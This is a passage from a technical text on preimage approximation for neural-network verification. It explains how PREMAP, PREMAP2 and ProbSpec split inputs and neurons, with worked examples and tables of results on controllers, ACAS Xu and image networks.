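In the parking example, a single polytope covers at most about 64% of lot 1. PREMAP increases this coverage by repeatedly splitting the box, and the order of the splits determines how soon it can stop. A preimage method with a coverage target can stop before refining the subregions that would add the least coverage, whereas a verifier must resolve every subregion to prove that a property holds.

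### The algorithm

Zhang and colleagues use the same loop for input splits and ReLU splits. For an under-approximation it runs as follows:

```
given: network f, box C, output condition O,
       target coverage r, iteration limit R

P := polytope for C
queue := { (C, P, gap of C) }

while coverage of all polytopes in queue < r
      and fewer than R iterations have run:
    remove the subregion S with the largest gap
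    choose a cut (an input coordinate or an unstable neuron)
    split S into S1 and S2
    compute polytopes P1 for S1 and P2 for S2, in parallel
    add (S1, P1, gap of S1) and (S2, P2, gap of S2) to queue

return all polytopes in queue
```

For an over-approximation, the loop continues while the coverage ratio is above its target. In the controller experiments, the target was 0.75 for under-approximations and 1.25 for over-approximations, with a limit of 1,000 iterations. Each iteration replaces one subregion with two, so k splits produce k + 1 subregions and at most k + 1 non-empty polytopes.

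The gap of a subregion is the volume that its polytope gets wrong. PREMAP estimates it from N random samples in the subregion S:

gap(S) = (vol(S)/N) × (samples in the preimage − samples in the polytope).

Both counts use the same samples, and an under-approximating polytope lies inside the preimage, so the difference is the number of preimage samples that the polytope misses. For an over-approximation, PREMAP reverses the subtraction and counts the samples that the polytope wrongly includes. Sampling error can make the loop refine a less useful subregion, but it can't make a polytope invalid.

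The toy network y = 1 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) illustrates the priority. Its preimage for y ≥ 0.5 has an area of 2.125, and the first cut is along x₁ = 0.

| Splits so far | Covered area | Coverage ratio | Gaps in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 1.625 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.59 | left half 0.5, right half 0.375 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.82 | right half 0.375, two finished pieces 0 |
| 3 | 2.125 | 1 | all 0 |

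After the first split, the loop picks the left half because its gap is larger, and cutting it along x₂ = 0 brings coverage to 0.82. Cutting the right half instead would have brought coverage to 0.76. The target is 0.8, so the priority rule saves one split.

The gap measures how much volume a subregion could still gain, which may be far more than the next cut will add. A large subregion with many unstable neurons can stay at the front of the queue for many iterations while its bounds barely improve. Estimating the actual gain would require trying cuts in every waiting subregion, with far more bound computations. PREMAP evaluates candidate cuts only after it has picked a subregion.

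### Stopping early

PREMAP is an anytime algorithm, so the user can stop it after any iteration and still get a valid answer. Each split replaces one subregion with two that fill the same space, so the subregions in the queue never overlap and together always fill the original box. Each polytope is valid on its own subregion, so the union of the polytopes is a valid approximation over the whole box. Stopping early only makes an under-approximation smaller or an over-approximation larger.

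An under-approximation can be correct but too small to be useful. Björklund and colleagues ran both versions of PREMAP with ReLU splits on Dubinsrejoin, the controller for a wingman aircraft, with a ten-minute limit and a coverage target of 0.75. Both results were correct, but the original PREMAP produced about 3,700 subregions with a coverage ratio of 0.000, while PREMAP2 reached 0.465 with about 1,400.

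Coverage usually rises unevenly. In another experiment, Björklund and colleagues allowed the pixels in a jagged triangle on a picture of a stop sign to become any amount brighter, imitating a sunbeam. At first PREMAP2 certified nothing, because the bounds were too loose. Coverage then rose, but more slowly as the subregions became smaller. The last few per cent can be especially hard to reach. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of polytopes for the cart-pole controller grew roughly in line with the target coverage, while for Dubinsrejoin it rose steeply as the target approached 1. They attribute the difference to Dubinsrejoin's larger network and larger number of output inequalities.

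### How PREMAP2 saves work

Most of the computation in each iteration goes into optimising the bounds of the two new subregions. PREMAP2 uses its samples to skip some of this work.

Some branches need no optimisation. If PREMAP2 is computing an under-approximation and none of a branch's samples lie in the preimage, a polytope there would add almost nothing, so PREMAP2 discards the branch. If it is computing an over-approximation and all the samples lie in the preimage, there is almost nothing to remove, so it keeps the whole branch and refines it no further. The approximation stays valid even if the samples are misleading, because an under-approximation may leave out preimage points and an over-approximation may include extra ones. PREMAP2 can then split the remaining branch again before optimising any bounds.

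PREMAP2 can also stabilise several neurons at once. It passes the samples through the network and looks for unstable neurons whose pre-activations have the same sign for every sample. For such a neuron, the other sign is either impossible, with the computed bounds too loose to show this, or occurs only in a tiny part of the subregion. PREMAP2 splits on all these neurons together, using a single pass through the network, before computing new bounds.

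This shortcut needs more care for over-approximations, which Björklund and colleagues don't discuss. Fixing a neuron's sign removes the part of the subregion where it has the other sign. For an under-approximation, that loses a little coverage at most, provided the stored polytope excludes the removed part. For an over-approximation, the removed part could contain preimage points that no sample hit, so the result would no longer be guaranteed to contain the whole preimage. With PREMAP2's default of 2,000 samples, a part that makes up 0.1% of the subregion has about a 14% chance of containing no sample. A sound over-approximation must therefore keep the removed part as a separate piece, or prove that it contains no preimage points.

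Batching also saves time by processing several subregions at once on a graphics processor. The original PREMAP already bounds the two halves of a split in parallel. PREMAP2 also takes more than one subregion from the queue per iteration, and the published experiments used two. This makes little difference to problems that need few splits. On harder problems, it helps when splitting the subregion with the largest gap brings little improvement, because splitting the next one in the queue may still improve the approximation. Memory use grows in proportion to the batch size, which limits how many subregions can be processed at once.

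Björklund and colleagues tested the shortcuts by switching them off on three image datasets. Without them, coverage improved more slowly for both kinds of approximation. Of the improvements they tested this way, only the new rules for choosing neurons helped more.

### Can a split make the approximation worse?

Both halves of a split are smaller than the original, and the neuron ranges can only narrow, but this does not guarantee a larger covered volume. In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues stated as a theorem that the two new under-approximating polytopes together contain the old one, so the covered volume never decreases. They qualified this in the 2025 version, writing in the main text that better local bounds "do not guarantee a global improvement" in volume. They also moved the theorem to an appendix and added that it holds "without stochastic optimisation".

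That condition is not enough. The layer-by-layer proof uses the claim that narrower neuron ranges give tighter lines around each ReLU. This is true of the upper line, because a chord over a shorter range lies closer to the ReLU's graph. It may not hold for the lower line α·h, because changing the slope tightens the line on one side of zero and loosens it on the other.

A one-neuron network is enough to show the problem. Let the input x lie between −1 and 0.9, and let the condition be ReLU(x) ≥ 0, which every input satisfies. Verifiers commonly set α to 1 when a neuron's upper bound u exceeds |l|, where l is its lower bound, and to 0 otherwise. We use this rule without optimisation.

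- On the whole interval, u = 0.9 and |l| = 1, so α = 0. The lower bound is 0 everywhere, and the under-approximation covers all 1.9 units of length.
- Bisecting the interval puts the cut at −0.05. In the left half the neuron is always inactive, so the output is exactly 0 and the approximation covers all 0.95 units.
- In the right half, u = 0.9 and |l| = 0.05, so α = 1. The lower bound is now x, which is non-negative only for x ≥ 0, and the approximation covers 0.9 of the 0.95 units.

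The split reduces the covered length from 1.9 to 1.85, so coverage falls from 100% to 97.4%. If the right half had kept α = 0, coverage would have stayed at 100%. For input splits, the theorem holds if every neuron keeps the same slope in all bounds, before and after the split.

ReLU splits in deeper layers need more than fixed slopes. Take an input x between −1 and 1, a first neuron a = ReLU(x), a second neuron with pre-activation z = a − 0.5, and the output ReLU(z). The condition is again that the output is at least 0, and all slopes are 0. Before the split, the lower bound is 0 and the approximation covers the whole box. In the branch z ≥ 0, where x ≥ 0.5, the method replaces ReLU(z) with z = a − 0.5 and then replaces a with its lower line, 0. The bound becomes −0.5, so the approximation covers no inputs in this branch, and coverage of the box drops to 75%. A split multiplier of β = 1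 raises the bound to z − z = 0, which restores full coverage. The first version of PREMAP had no such multipliers.

The obvious remedy is to start both halves with the parent's slopes and with multipliers that reproduce its lower line after a ReLU split. The optimiser then starts from bounds at least as good as the parent's, but it can still move away from them. In the one-neuron example, PREMAP's smoothed volume objective favours α = 0 on the whole interval and α = 1 on the right half. Moving from 0 to 1 in the right half reduces the covered length but raises the objective's average per sample from 0.50 to about 0.60, because the higher bound at large x raises the objective much more than the small loss near zero lowers it.

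The loop should therefore also keep the parent's polytope as a fallback. The parent's bounds remain valid in both halves because each half lies inside the region they were computed for. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same fact to run a computationally intensive bounding step once on the full region and reuse the result in every later subregion. After optimising a half, the loop can compare the new polytope with the part of the parent's polytope in that half, and keep whichever contains more samples. This comparison only evaluates a few linear functions at each sample, which takes far less computation than finding new bounds. In PREMAP's published pseudocode, the new polytopes replace the parent's without this comparison.

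Over-approximations can get worse in the same way, but they have a simpler fix, which is to intersect the old polytope with the new one. The preimage lies inside both, so it also lies inside their intersection, which is a polytope no larger than either. This doesn't work for under-approximations, which would need the union of the two polytopes, because a union of polytopes is usually not a polytope.

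### Why over-approximations usually need fewer pieces

In the controller experiments of Zhang and colleagues, which used input splits, over-approximations always needed fewer polytopes than under-approximations. Each row below is one input region. The target ratio was 0.75 for under-approximations and 1.25 for over-approximations.

| Controller | Region | Polytopes, under | Polytopes, over | Seconds, under | Seconds, over |
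|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Small | 25 | 1 | 13.3 | 2.1 |
| Cart-pole | Medium | 42 | 8 | 19.7 | 5.8 |
| Cart-pole | Large | 66 | 22 | 30.6 | 11.5 |
| Lunar lander | Small | 18 | 1 | 14.5 | 2.4 |
| Lunar lander | Medium | 67 | 23 | 48.5 | 19.2 |
| Lunar lander | Large | 97 | 90 | 76.2 | 72.3 |
| Dubinsrejoin | Small | 211 | 20 | 182.8 | 18.7 |
| Dubinsrejoin | Medium | 409 | 23 | 323.8 | 24.8 |
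| Dubinsrejoin | Large | 677 | 43 | 589.9 | 41.5 |

Zhang and colleagues explain this by the boundaries of each subregion, which every polytope includes as constraints. For an over-approximation, these constraints already exclude everything outside the subregion, so the other inequalities have less to exclude. An under-approximation has to lie inside the subregion anyway, and its other inequalities must guarantee the output condition at every point it keeps.

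The number of output inequalities probably matters too. Each one adds a half-space, which can only remove volume. This helps an over-approximation, which starts too large. In an under-approximation, every half-space removes some valid inputs along with the invalid ones, and these losses accumulate. Dubinsrejoin has the largest difference in the table, and it has six output inequalities, compared with one for the cart-pole and three for the lunar lander.

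The advantage also depends on how much of the box the preimage fills. When the bounds are useless, an under-approximation is empty and has a ratio of 0, while an over-approximation is the whole box. If the preimage fills a share p of the box, the over-approximation's ratio is then 1/p, so it meets a target of 1.25 before any refinement whenever p is at least 0.8. This happened with some patches on handwritten digits, so Zhang and colleagues tightened the target to 1.1 for a 10 × 10 patch in the centre and to 1.05 for a 16 × 15 patch in the corner. PREMAP then needed 387 and 616 polytopes, respectively.

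In the parking task, by contrast, each lot fills only about a quarter of the box, so the box alone has a ratio of about 4. Over-approximations have no advantage there. Three of the four lots need the same number of polytopes for both kinds of approximation, and the other needs four for the over-approximation and three for the under-approximation. The lunar lander may be another exception. In the comparison with INVPROP, PREMAP used 12 polytopes for the under-approximation and 90 for the over-approximation, but the figure of 12 matches none of the runs in the table, so it may come from a different region.

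Björklund and colleagues found many trivial over-approximations on images, because most small changes to an image don't alter the predicted class. They tested PREMAP2 on traffic signs with patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, using targets of 0.9 and 1.1. The table gives the share of cases that PREMAP2 completed within ten minutes. Hard cases are those in which at least one of the compared methods had to split.

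| Network | Under, all cases | Over, all cases | Under, hard cases | Over, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 85% | 94% | 79% | 61% |
| Convolutional | 70% | 94% | 68% | 50% |

Over-approximations did better overall but worse on the hard cases. Judging from the percentages, only about 12% to 15% of the over-approximations were hard, compared with roughly 70% of the under-approximations for the fully connected network and over 90% for the convolutional one. The two groups of hard cases contain different images and patches, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, most of the over-approximations' advantage on these images comes from cases where the box was already good enough, and an over-approximation that needs splitting can be just as difficult as an under-approximation.

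## Choosing which input coordinate to cut

Once the refinement loop has picked a subregion for an input split, PREMAP only has to choose which coordinate to cut, because it always cuts at the midpoint of the coordinate's range. A quick rule for choosing may waste cuts on coordinates that hardly affect the output, but a careful rule has to bound many candidate boxes before every cut.

### The longest edge

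The simplest rule cuts the coordinate with the widest range. It requires computing bounds only for the two resulting halves, and it eventually cuts every coordinate. However, it uses no information about the network, and the coordinate it selects depends on the units of the inputs.

In the cart-pole box that Zhang and colleagues used in 2023, the cart's position spans 1, its speed spans 2 and the pole's speed spans up to 2, but the pole's angle spans only 0.2. When the pole's speed spans the full 2, the rule halves the position three times and each speed four times before it first cuts the angle. By then a subregion holds 1/2,048 of the box, so a run with a few dozen splits is very unlikely to cut the angle at all.

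### Trying every coordinate

The first version of PREMAP used a greedy rule. For each coordinate, it halved the input region along that coordinate, computed a polytope in each half, and estimated the polytopes' total volume from samples. It then cut the coordinate with the largest total, or the smallest for an over-approximation.

Zhang and colleagues compared this volume rule with cutting the longest edge on under-approximations. The coverage target was 0.90 for parking and VCAS, and 0.75 for the controllers.

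| Task | Inputs | Polytopes, longest edge | Polytopes, volume rule | Seconds, longest edge | Seconds, volume rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| VCAS | 4 | 72 | 13 | 30.8 | 13.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 34 | 32 | 12.3 | 17.2 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 238 | 130 | 119.7 | 154.9 |
| Dubinsrejoin | 8 | 105 | 83 | 65.9 | 112.0 |

On average, the volume rule needed 42% fewer polytopes but 30% more time. It was a clear improvement only on VCAS, where it reduced both. On the cart-pole it saved two polytopes out of 34, so neglecting the pole's angle did little harm. The volume rule is better when a short list of polytopes is needed, perhaps because another program has to process each one. If the only goal is to reach the target quickly, cutting the longest edge was the better choice on all three controllers.

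Choosing the right subregion mattered more than choosing the right coordinate. When Zhang and colleagues kept the volume rule but picked subregions at random, the average number of polytopes rose from 52 to 246, and on Dubinsrejoin the method reached the iteration limit at 62% coverage.

### What the greedy search costs

With d input coordinates, a greedy rule must bound 2d candidate halves at every split, while a rule that always cuts the longest edge bounds only two. The benefit of each cut also shrinks as d grows. The width of a first-layer neuron's range is the sum of contributions from all the inputs, and halving one input's range halves only that input's contribution. If all inputs contribute equally, one cut narrows the neuron's range by a fraction 1/(2d).

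| Inputs | Example | Halves to bound per split | Narrowing of a first-layer range per cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cart-pole | 8 | 12.5% |
| 8 | Lunar lander | 16 | 6.25% |
| 784 | Handwritten digits | 1,568 | 0.06% |

For small d, parallel hardware does much of the extra work simultaneously, so run time increases less than the amount of work. On the lunar lander, the volume rule made 129 splits and considered about 2,060 candidate halves, while the longest-edge rule made 237 splits and bounded 474 halves. The volume rule considered more than four times as many halves, but its run took only 29% longer.

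The greedy rule no longer works at 784 inputs. Zhang and colleagues report that on MNIST it would need hundreds of parallel processes, each with large intermediate arrays, which can easily exceed a graphics processor's memory. The samples alone could exceed it. PREMAP's 2023 experiments used 10,000 samples to estimate each volume. If each of the 1,568 halves has its own 10,000 samples of 784 numbers, they take up about 49 gigabytes in single precision, while the NVIDIA 2080 Ti used in those experiments has 11 gigabytes of memory. Processing the halves in smaller batches would solve the memory problem, but it would take longer, and each cut would still achieve very little.

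### When every volume is zero

Early in a run, the bounds can be so loose that the under-approximation is empty whichever coordinate the algorithm cuts. All the volumes are then zero, so the volume rule can't determine which cut is best, and more computing power doesn't fix this.

A small network shows the problem. It has three inputs between −1 and 1, and the condition is g ≥ 0 with

g = 1 − 1.5|x₁| − 1.5|x₂|.

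The third input has no effect. Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLU neurons, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On the full range, the upper linear bounds of the two neurons add up to 1, so linear relaxation gives g ≥ 1 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −2 everywhere. The polytope is therefore empty.

- Cutting x₁ at zero makes |x₁| exact in each half. The bound rises to −0.5 − 1.5|x₁|, which is still negative everywhere.
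- Cutting x₂ has the same effect with the roles exchanged.
- Cutting x₃ leaves the bound at −2.

The volume rule scores all three cuts as zero. If it picks x₃, the same tie recurs in both halves, and it can keep cutting x₃ forever without covering any of the preimage. Cutting along x₁ instead, and then cutting both halves along x₂, makes every neuron stable and gives the exact preimage.

Sampling makes such ties more common, because every sample can miss a small polytope, which then looks empty. If a polytope fills 0.01% of a half, 10,000 samples all miss it about 37% of the time. On the cart-pole, the number of polytopes fell as Zhang and colleagues increased the sample size, and levelled off at around 10,000 samples.

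### The smoothed score

The journal version of PREMAP still tries every coordinate, but its score also reflects how close each sample is to satisfying the bounds. Suppose a cut produces a left half with lower bounds Lᵢˡ and a right half with lower bounds Lᵢʳ. With N samples sⱼ from the left half and N samples tⱼ from the right, the score is

(vol(S)/N) × [ Σⱼ σ(minᵢ Lᵢˡ(sⱼ)) + Σⱼ σ(minᵢ Lᵢʳ(tⱼ)) ],

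where S is the subregion before the cut and σ is the sigmoid function. PREMAP cuts the coordinate with the highest score. For an over-approximation it puts the upper bounds in the same formula and picks the lowest score. This helps when every candidate polytope fills its whole half, which would leave the volume rule with a tie as well.

The formula resembles the objective for tuning the slopes, but it keeps the exact minimum over the output inequalities. PREMAP doesn't need the log-sum-exp approximation here because it only compares d scores and doesn't need a gradient.

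In the three-input example, the average sigmoid value is 0.23 after a cut along x₁ or x₂, and 0.12 after a cut along x₃. The smoothed rule therefore rules out x₃, the useless coordinate, even though none of the three cuts adds any volume yet.

The score depends on the scale of the outputs, which doesn't affect the preimage. If we multiply g by 1,000, for example, the lower bound is at most −500 after any cut. In single precision, the sigmoid of such a number rounds to zero, so the cuts tie again. The published formula has no setting for scale, so rescaling a network with very large outputs first may help.

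Zhang and colleagues tested the smoothed rule against the volume rule on the three controllers. For under-approximations, the smoothed rule reduced the number of polytopes by 43.6% and the time by 51.0% on average. For over-approximations, the reductions were 50.8% and 49.6%. Both rules bound the same 2d halves at each split, so the smoothed rule is faster because it needs fewer splits.

For under-approximations, the rule helped most on the lunar lander, where it used 80.8% fewer polytopes and took 81.2% less time. If the reported averages are plain means over the three controllers, the reductions for the other two were only about 25% in polytopes and 36% in time, on average. The rule presumably helps most where the early polytopes are empty or nearly empty.

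The comparison doesn't include the longest-edge rule. In 2023, the volume rule took 30% longer than the longest-edge rule, and the smoothed rule takes about half as long as the volume rule, so the smoothed rule should take roughly a third less time than the longest-edge rule. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different input boxes.

### Widening the input range

The controller experiments also show how the work grows with the size of the input box. The small, medium and large boxes differ only in the range of one input: the pole's angular speed for the cart-pole, the vertical speed for the lunar lander, and the wingman's vertical position for Dubinsrejoin. All runs used the smoothed rule.

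| Controller | Range | Polytopes, under | Coverage, under | Seconds, under | Polytopes, over | Coverage, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | −2 to −1 | 25 | 0.766 | 13.3 | 1 | 1.213 |
| Cart-pole | −2 to −0.5 | 42 | 0.750 | 19.7 | 8 | 1.242 |
| Cart-pole | −2 to 0 | 66 | 0.755 | 30.6 | 22 | 1.246 |
| Lunar lander | −1 to 0 | 18 | 0.754 | 14.5 | 1 | 1.068 |
| Lunar lander | −2 to 0 | 67 | 0.751 | 48.5 | 23 | 1.246 |
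| Lunar lander | −4 to 0 | 97 | 0.751 | 76.2 | 90 | 1.249 |
| Dubinsrejoin | −0.1 to 0.1 | 211 | 0.751 | 182.8 | 20 | 1.242 |
| Dubinsrejoin | −0.2 to 0.2 | 409 | 0.750 | 323.8 | 23 | 1.241 |
| Dubinsrejoin | −0.3 to 0.3 | 677 | 0.750 | 589.9 | 43 | 1.244 |

Every run reached its target. Zhang and colleagues report that the number of polytopes in under-approximations grows roughly linearly with the size of the input region. Dubinsrejoin fits this best, with 102 to 113 polytopes for every 0.1 of width. The lunar lander fits it less well, because the first doubling of the range nearly quadrupled the number of polytopes and the second raised it by only 45%. The time per polytope stayed almost constant for each controller, at about half a second for the cart-pole and 0.7 to 0.9 seconds for the other two.

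Linear growth in the number of polytopes is manageable when one coordinate's range widens, but a user may want to widen every range. If each coordinate behaved like the one in the experiment, doubling every range would multiply the number of polytopes by 2⁴ = 16 for the cart-pole and by 2⁸ = 256 for the other two controllers.

These figures are not comparable with those in the 2023 paper, because the later experiments used different input boxes. The earlier version of PREMAP needed only 8, 17 and 32 polytopes for the same three ranges of the pole's speed, but the later experiments doubled the range of the cart's position, which made the boxes twice as large. For the lunar lander, the count for the range from −1 to 0 fell from 71 polytopes to 18, but the later experiments used a smaller box, with a narrower range for the two leg-contact inputs.

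### Why the last few per cent need so many pieces

The number of polytopes can rise steeply as the coverage target approaches 1, as it did for Dubinsrejoin. In a deliberately awkward example, the input region is the square −1 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1 and the condition is −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≥ 0, which holds exactly where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The preimage is the triangle below a diagonal. In any box that the diagonal crosses, the neuron is unstable and the lower bound guarantees the condition at no more than one corner. The under-approximation therefore consists only of boxes that lie entirely inside the triangle. Cutting a crossed box along both coordinates gives four smaller boxes. One lies inside the triangle, one lies outside it, and the diagonal crosses the other two.

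| Coverage | Polytopes | Splits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3 |
| 75% | 3 | 9 |
| 87.5% | 7 | 21 |
| 93.75% | 15 | 45 |
| 96.9% | 31 | 93 |

Each time the missing share halves, the number of polytopes roughly doubles. The number grows faster with more inputs, because the boxes have to cover a boundary with more dimensions. Halving the sides of the boxes along a slanted boundary in d dimensions multiplies their number by about 2^(d−1), which is 8 for four inputs and 128 for eight.

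No rule for choosing coordinates helps in this example, because the two coordinates are equally good at every step. Every input cut is parallel to an axis, so it cannot follow the slanted boundary. A single ReLU split along x₁ + x₂ = 0 would give the exact preimage. Real networks are usually easier, because their kinks seldom lie exactly on the preimage boundary, and PREMAP's slanted polytopes can then cover part of a box that the boundary crosses.

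### ProbSpec: input cuts only, and both bounds in one run

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes ProbSpec, which splits only inputs. ProbSpec computes the probability that a random input meets a condition g(x) ≥ 0, for example to check whether a hiring network treats two groups fairly. If all inputs in the box are equally likely, this probability is the fraction of the box that the preimage occupies.

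An earlier version of the paper, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), sets out the algorithm. It starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 on the probability, and repeats four steps:

1. Take the most probable boxes from the list of undecided ones.
2. Use linear relaxation to compute the smallest and largest values that g could have on each box.
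3. If the smallest value is at least 0, the whole box meets the condition, so add its probability to the lower bound. If the largest value is below 0, the whole box fails, so subtract its probability from the upper bound. Remove decided boxes from the list.
4. Cut each remaining box in two and return the halves to the list.

The true probability lies between the two bounds, which differ by the total probability of the undecided boxes. One run gives both an under-approximation, made of the boxes that certainly meet the condition, and an over-approximation, made of everything except the boxes that certainly fail. PREMAP needs two runs to produce both, because it tunes its slopes and chooses its cuts for one kind of approximation at a time.

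A box doesn't improve ProbSpec's bounds until ProbSpec has decided the whole box. In the toy network y = 1 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) with the condition y ≥ 0.5, PREMAP recovers the exact preimage after three cuts. After the same three cuts, ProbSpec has decided only the quarter where both inputs are negative, so it can conclude only that the preimage fills between 25% and 100% of the square. The true share is 53%. However, ProbSpec can calculate the probability of a box with a formula instead of estimating volumes from samples.

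ProbSpec's main splitting rule, BaBSB, also tries every coordinate, but it bounds the candidate halves with interval arithmetic. This technique passes only a lower and an upper number through each neuron, so it needs much less computation than linear relaxation and gives looser bounds. If the two halves have lower bounds l₁ and l₂ and upper bounds u₁ and u₂, the score of the cut is

max( max(l₁, l₂), −min(u₁, u₂) ).

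A high score means at least one half is close to a decision, whether good or bad. PREMAP could apply this idea by using interval arithmetic to narrow hundreds of coordinates to a few and computing polytopes only for those.

BaBSB can produce ties too. In the three-input example, the upper bound is 1 after every cut. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −3.5 after a cut along x₁ or x₂ and −5 after a cut along x₃, so the score is −1 for all three cuts. Boetius and colleagues therefore propose a mixed rule that cuts the longest edge at every k-th level and uses BaBSB at the others. This ensures that every coordinate keeps being cut, and they prove that the two bounds converge to the true probability, provided that g is exactly 0 with probability zero. BaBSB alone has no such guarantee, although it performed best in their experiments, with the mixed rule close behind. Adding an occasional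 longest-edge cut to PREMAP's greedy rules would be an equally simple safeguard.

The method cuts an unbounded range at zero, then at points whose distance from zero doubles each time. For whole numbers such as age, it rounds the cut point. For categorical inputs such as occupation, it separates one category from the rest.

Boetius and colleagues bounded the share of inputs that violate a safety property in ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for crewless aircraft, and measured how fast the bounds tightened on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The coverage ratios in the last column are the one-hour bounds divided by the exact rate.

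| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Coverage ratios after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43% | 0.78 and 1.22 |
| N₄,₉ | 0.00–3.31% | 0.00–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15% | 0.53 and 1.93 |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20% | 0.90 and 1.17 |

An exact counting tool took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours on more powerful hardware. Ten seconds of ProbSpec is enough to show that violations are rarer than 5%. Locating most of the violating inputs takes far longer, and for N₄,₉ an hour is only enough to find about half of them. These inputs fill 0.15% of the box, so even a thin layer of undecided boxes around them is large by comparison.

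Boetius and colleagues see neuron splits as a promising next step, but these splits create regions that are not boxes, and calculating the probability of such a region takes a lot of computation. The 2025 paper *BaB-prob* applies neuron splits to this kind of problem.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li et al., 2026) chooses input cuts by fitting regression trees to points sampled near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. A regression tree divides data by repeatedly choosing a coordinate and a threshold, so the samples can determine both which coordinate to cut and where to cut it, without computing bounds on the two halves produced by every candidate cut. The paper reports a clear improvement over earlier methods on ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller.

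## Choosing which neuron to cut at

For a ReLU split, PREMAP has to choose one of the unstable neurons in the subregion it has picked. When it chooses an input to split, it computes bounds on both halves for every candidate cut. Doing the same for neurons would take far too long, because an image classifier can have thousands of unstable ones. PREMAP therefore scores each neuron using values it already has or can get quickly: the bounds on the neuron's pre-activation, the linear bounds on the output, and the neuron's pre-activations on the random samples. Scoring all the neurons takes about as much computation as passing the samples through the network once.

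### What one cut changes

Suppose an unstable neuron's pre-activation h ranges from l to u. Cutting at h = 0 makes its ReLU linear in each branch, which removes the neuron's own relaxation error.

A cut helps the negative branch more than the positive one. In the negative branch the neuron always outputs 0, so errors from earlier layers can't reach the output through it. In the positive branch it passes on h unchanged, along with any error in the bounds on h. Before the cut, the upper line of the relaxation passed on only part of that error, because its slope, u/(u − l), is less than 1. First-layer neurons have no such error to pass on, because their pre-activations are exact weighted sums of the inputs.

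In the later versions of PREMAP, the cut can also tighten the bounds on the rest of the network through split multipliers or recomputed ranges.

### Scores built for the worst case

Yes-or-no verifiers also split on neurons and have several rules for choosing them. *Learning to Split* (2025), which trains a verifier to choose its own cuts, lists four common ones:

- Polarity prefers neurons whose range is centred on zero.
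- Pseudo-impact prefers neurons where earlier cuts helped most.
- Sum of infeasibilities prefers neurons whose values in the relaxed problem are furthest from what a real ReLU would output.
- BaBSR prefers neurons whose cut should tighten the output bound most.

BaBSR estimates this tightening without computing new bounds. As *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a cut removes the neuron's relaxation term from the formula for the bound, and the coefficient passed back through the neuron either becomes zero or stays unchanged. BaBSR substitutes these values into the formula and measures the difference.

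Zhang and colleagues argue that such rules don't suit preimages, because they aim to raise the output's lower bound at the single worst input. A higher minimum may add no volume at all. To see this, we can add a third neuron to the toy network:

y = 1 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) + 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5).

The third neuron is active only near the corner (1, 1), where the condition y ≥ 0.5 fails anyway, so the preimage still has an area of 2.125. The usual starting slope for this neuron is 0, and the lower bound is again −(x₁ + x₂)/2, which has a minimum of −1. The under-approximation covers 24% of the preimage.

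- Cutting at the third neuron raises the minimum to −0.75, but coverage stays at 24%.
- Cutting at the first neuron leaves the minimum at −1, but coverage rises to 59%.

A verifier that wants the highest minimum would choose the third neuron, and that cut would add no coverage.

### PREMAP's balance rule

PREMAP instead chooses the neuron that divides the subregion most evenly. It passes the samples through the network and finds p, the share of samples on which the neuron's pre-activation is at least zero. The score is

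balance = 1 − |2p − 1|,

which is 1 for an even division and 0 if all the samples fall on one side. The highest score belongs to the neuron with the smallest estimated difference in volume between its two branches. In the example above, the first neuron scores 1 and the third about 0.06, so the rule makes the right choice.

Cutting evenly also makes branches run out of samples more slowly. The original PREMAP draws one large set of samples at the start and divides it at every cut. It needs samples in each branch to estimate volumes, tune the bounds and score the next neurons. If a cut sends 1% of 10,000 samples to one branch, that branch has 100, and a second such cut leaves one. After ten even cuts, each branch still has about ten samples. PREMAP2 draws new samples when a branch runs short, so it needs even cuts less.

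However, Björklund and colleagues point out that balance doesn't show how much a cut will tighten the bounds. A neuron can split the samples evenly and have almost no influence on the output.

### PREMAP2's ten scores

Björklund and colleagues tested ten scores. They divided each score that can exceed 1 by its largest value among the unstable neurons. In the table, hⱼ is the neuron's pre-activation on sample j, and A is how steeply the linear output bound changes with the neuron's pre-activation, summed over the output inequalities.

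| Group | Score | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sample balance | balance | 2 × the smaller of p and 1 − p (the same as the formula above) |
| | soft | as balance, but with the average of σ(hⱼ) in place of p |
| Width of the bounds | lower | −l |
| | width | u − l |
| | loose | (u − l) − (largest hⱼ − smallest hⱼ) |
| | bound | 1 − (largest hⱼ − smallest hⱼ)/(u − l) |
| Looseness of the relaxation | gap | −ul/(u − l) |
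| | area | A·l² |
| | under | −A·l |
| | extra | A × the average of −hⱼ over samples with hⱼ < 0 |

The scores "loose" and "bound" compare the computed range with the range the samples reach. A large difference suggests the computed bounds are poor, although the samples may have missed the extremes.

The last three scores estimate the error that a cut would remove in the negative branch. There the true neuron contributes a constant, while the linear bound still has slope A. The error therefore forms a triangle that is −l wide and −A·l high. "Under" is the height of this triangle, "area" is twice its area (the factor of two makes no difference after the division), and "extra" is its average height at the samples. If most samples lie close to zero, "extra" is small even when l is far below zero, so it reflects the error at typical inputs rather than the most extreme one.

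A two-neuron network shows why A matters. On the usual square, let

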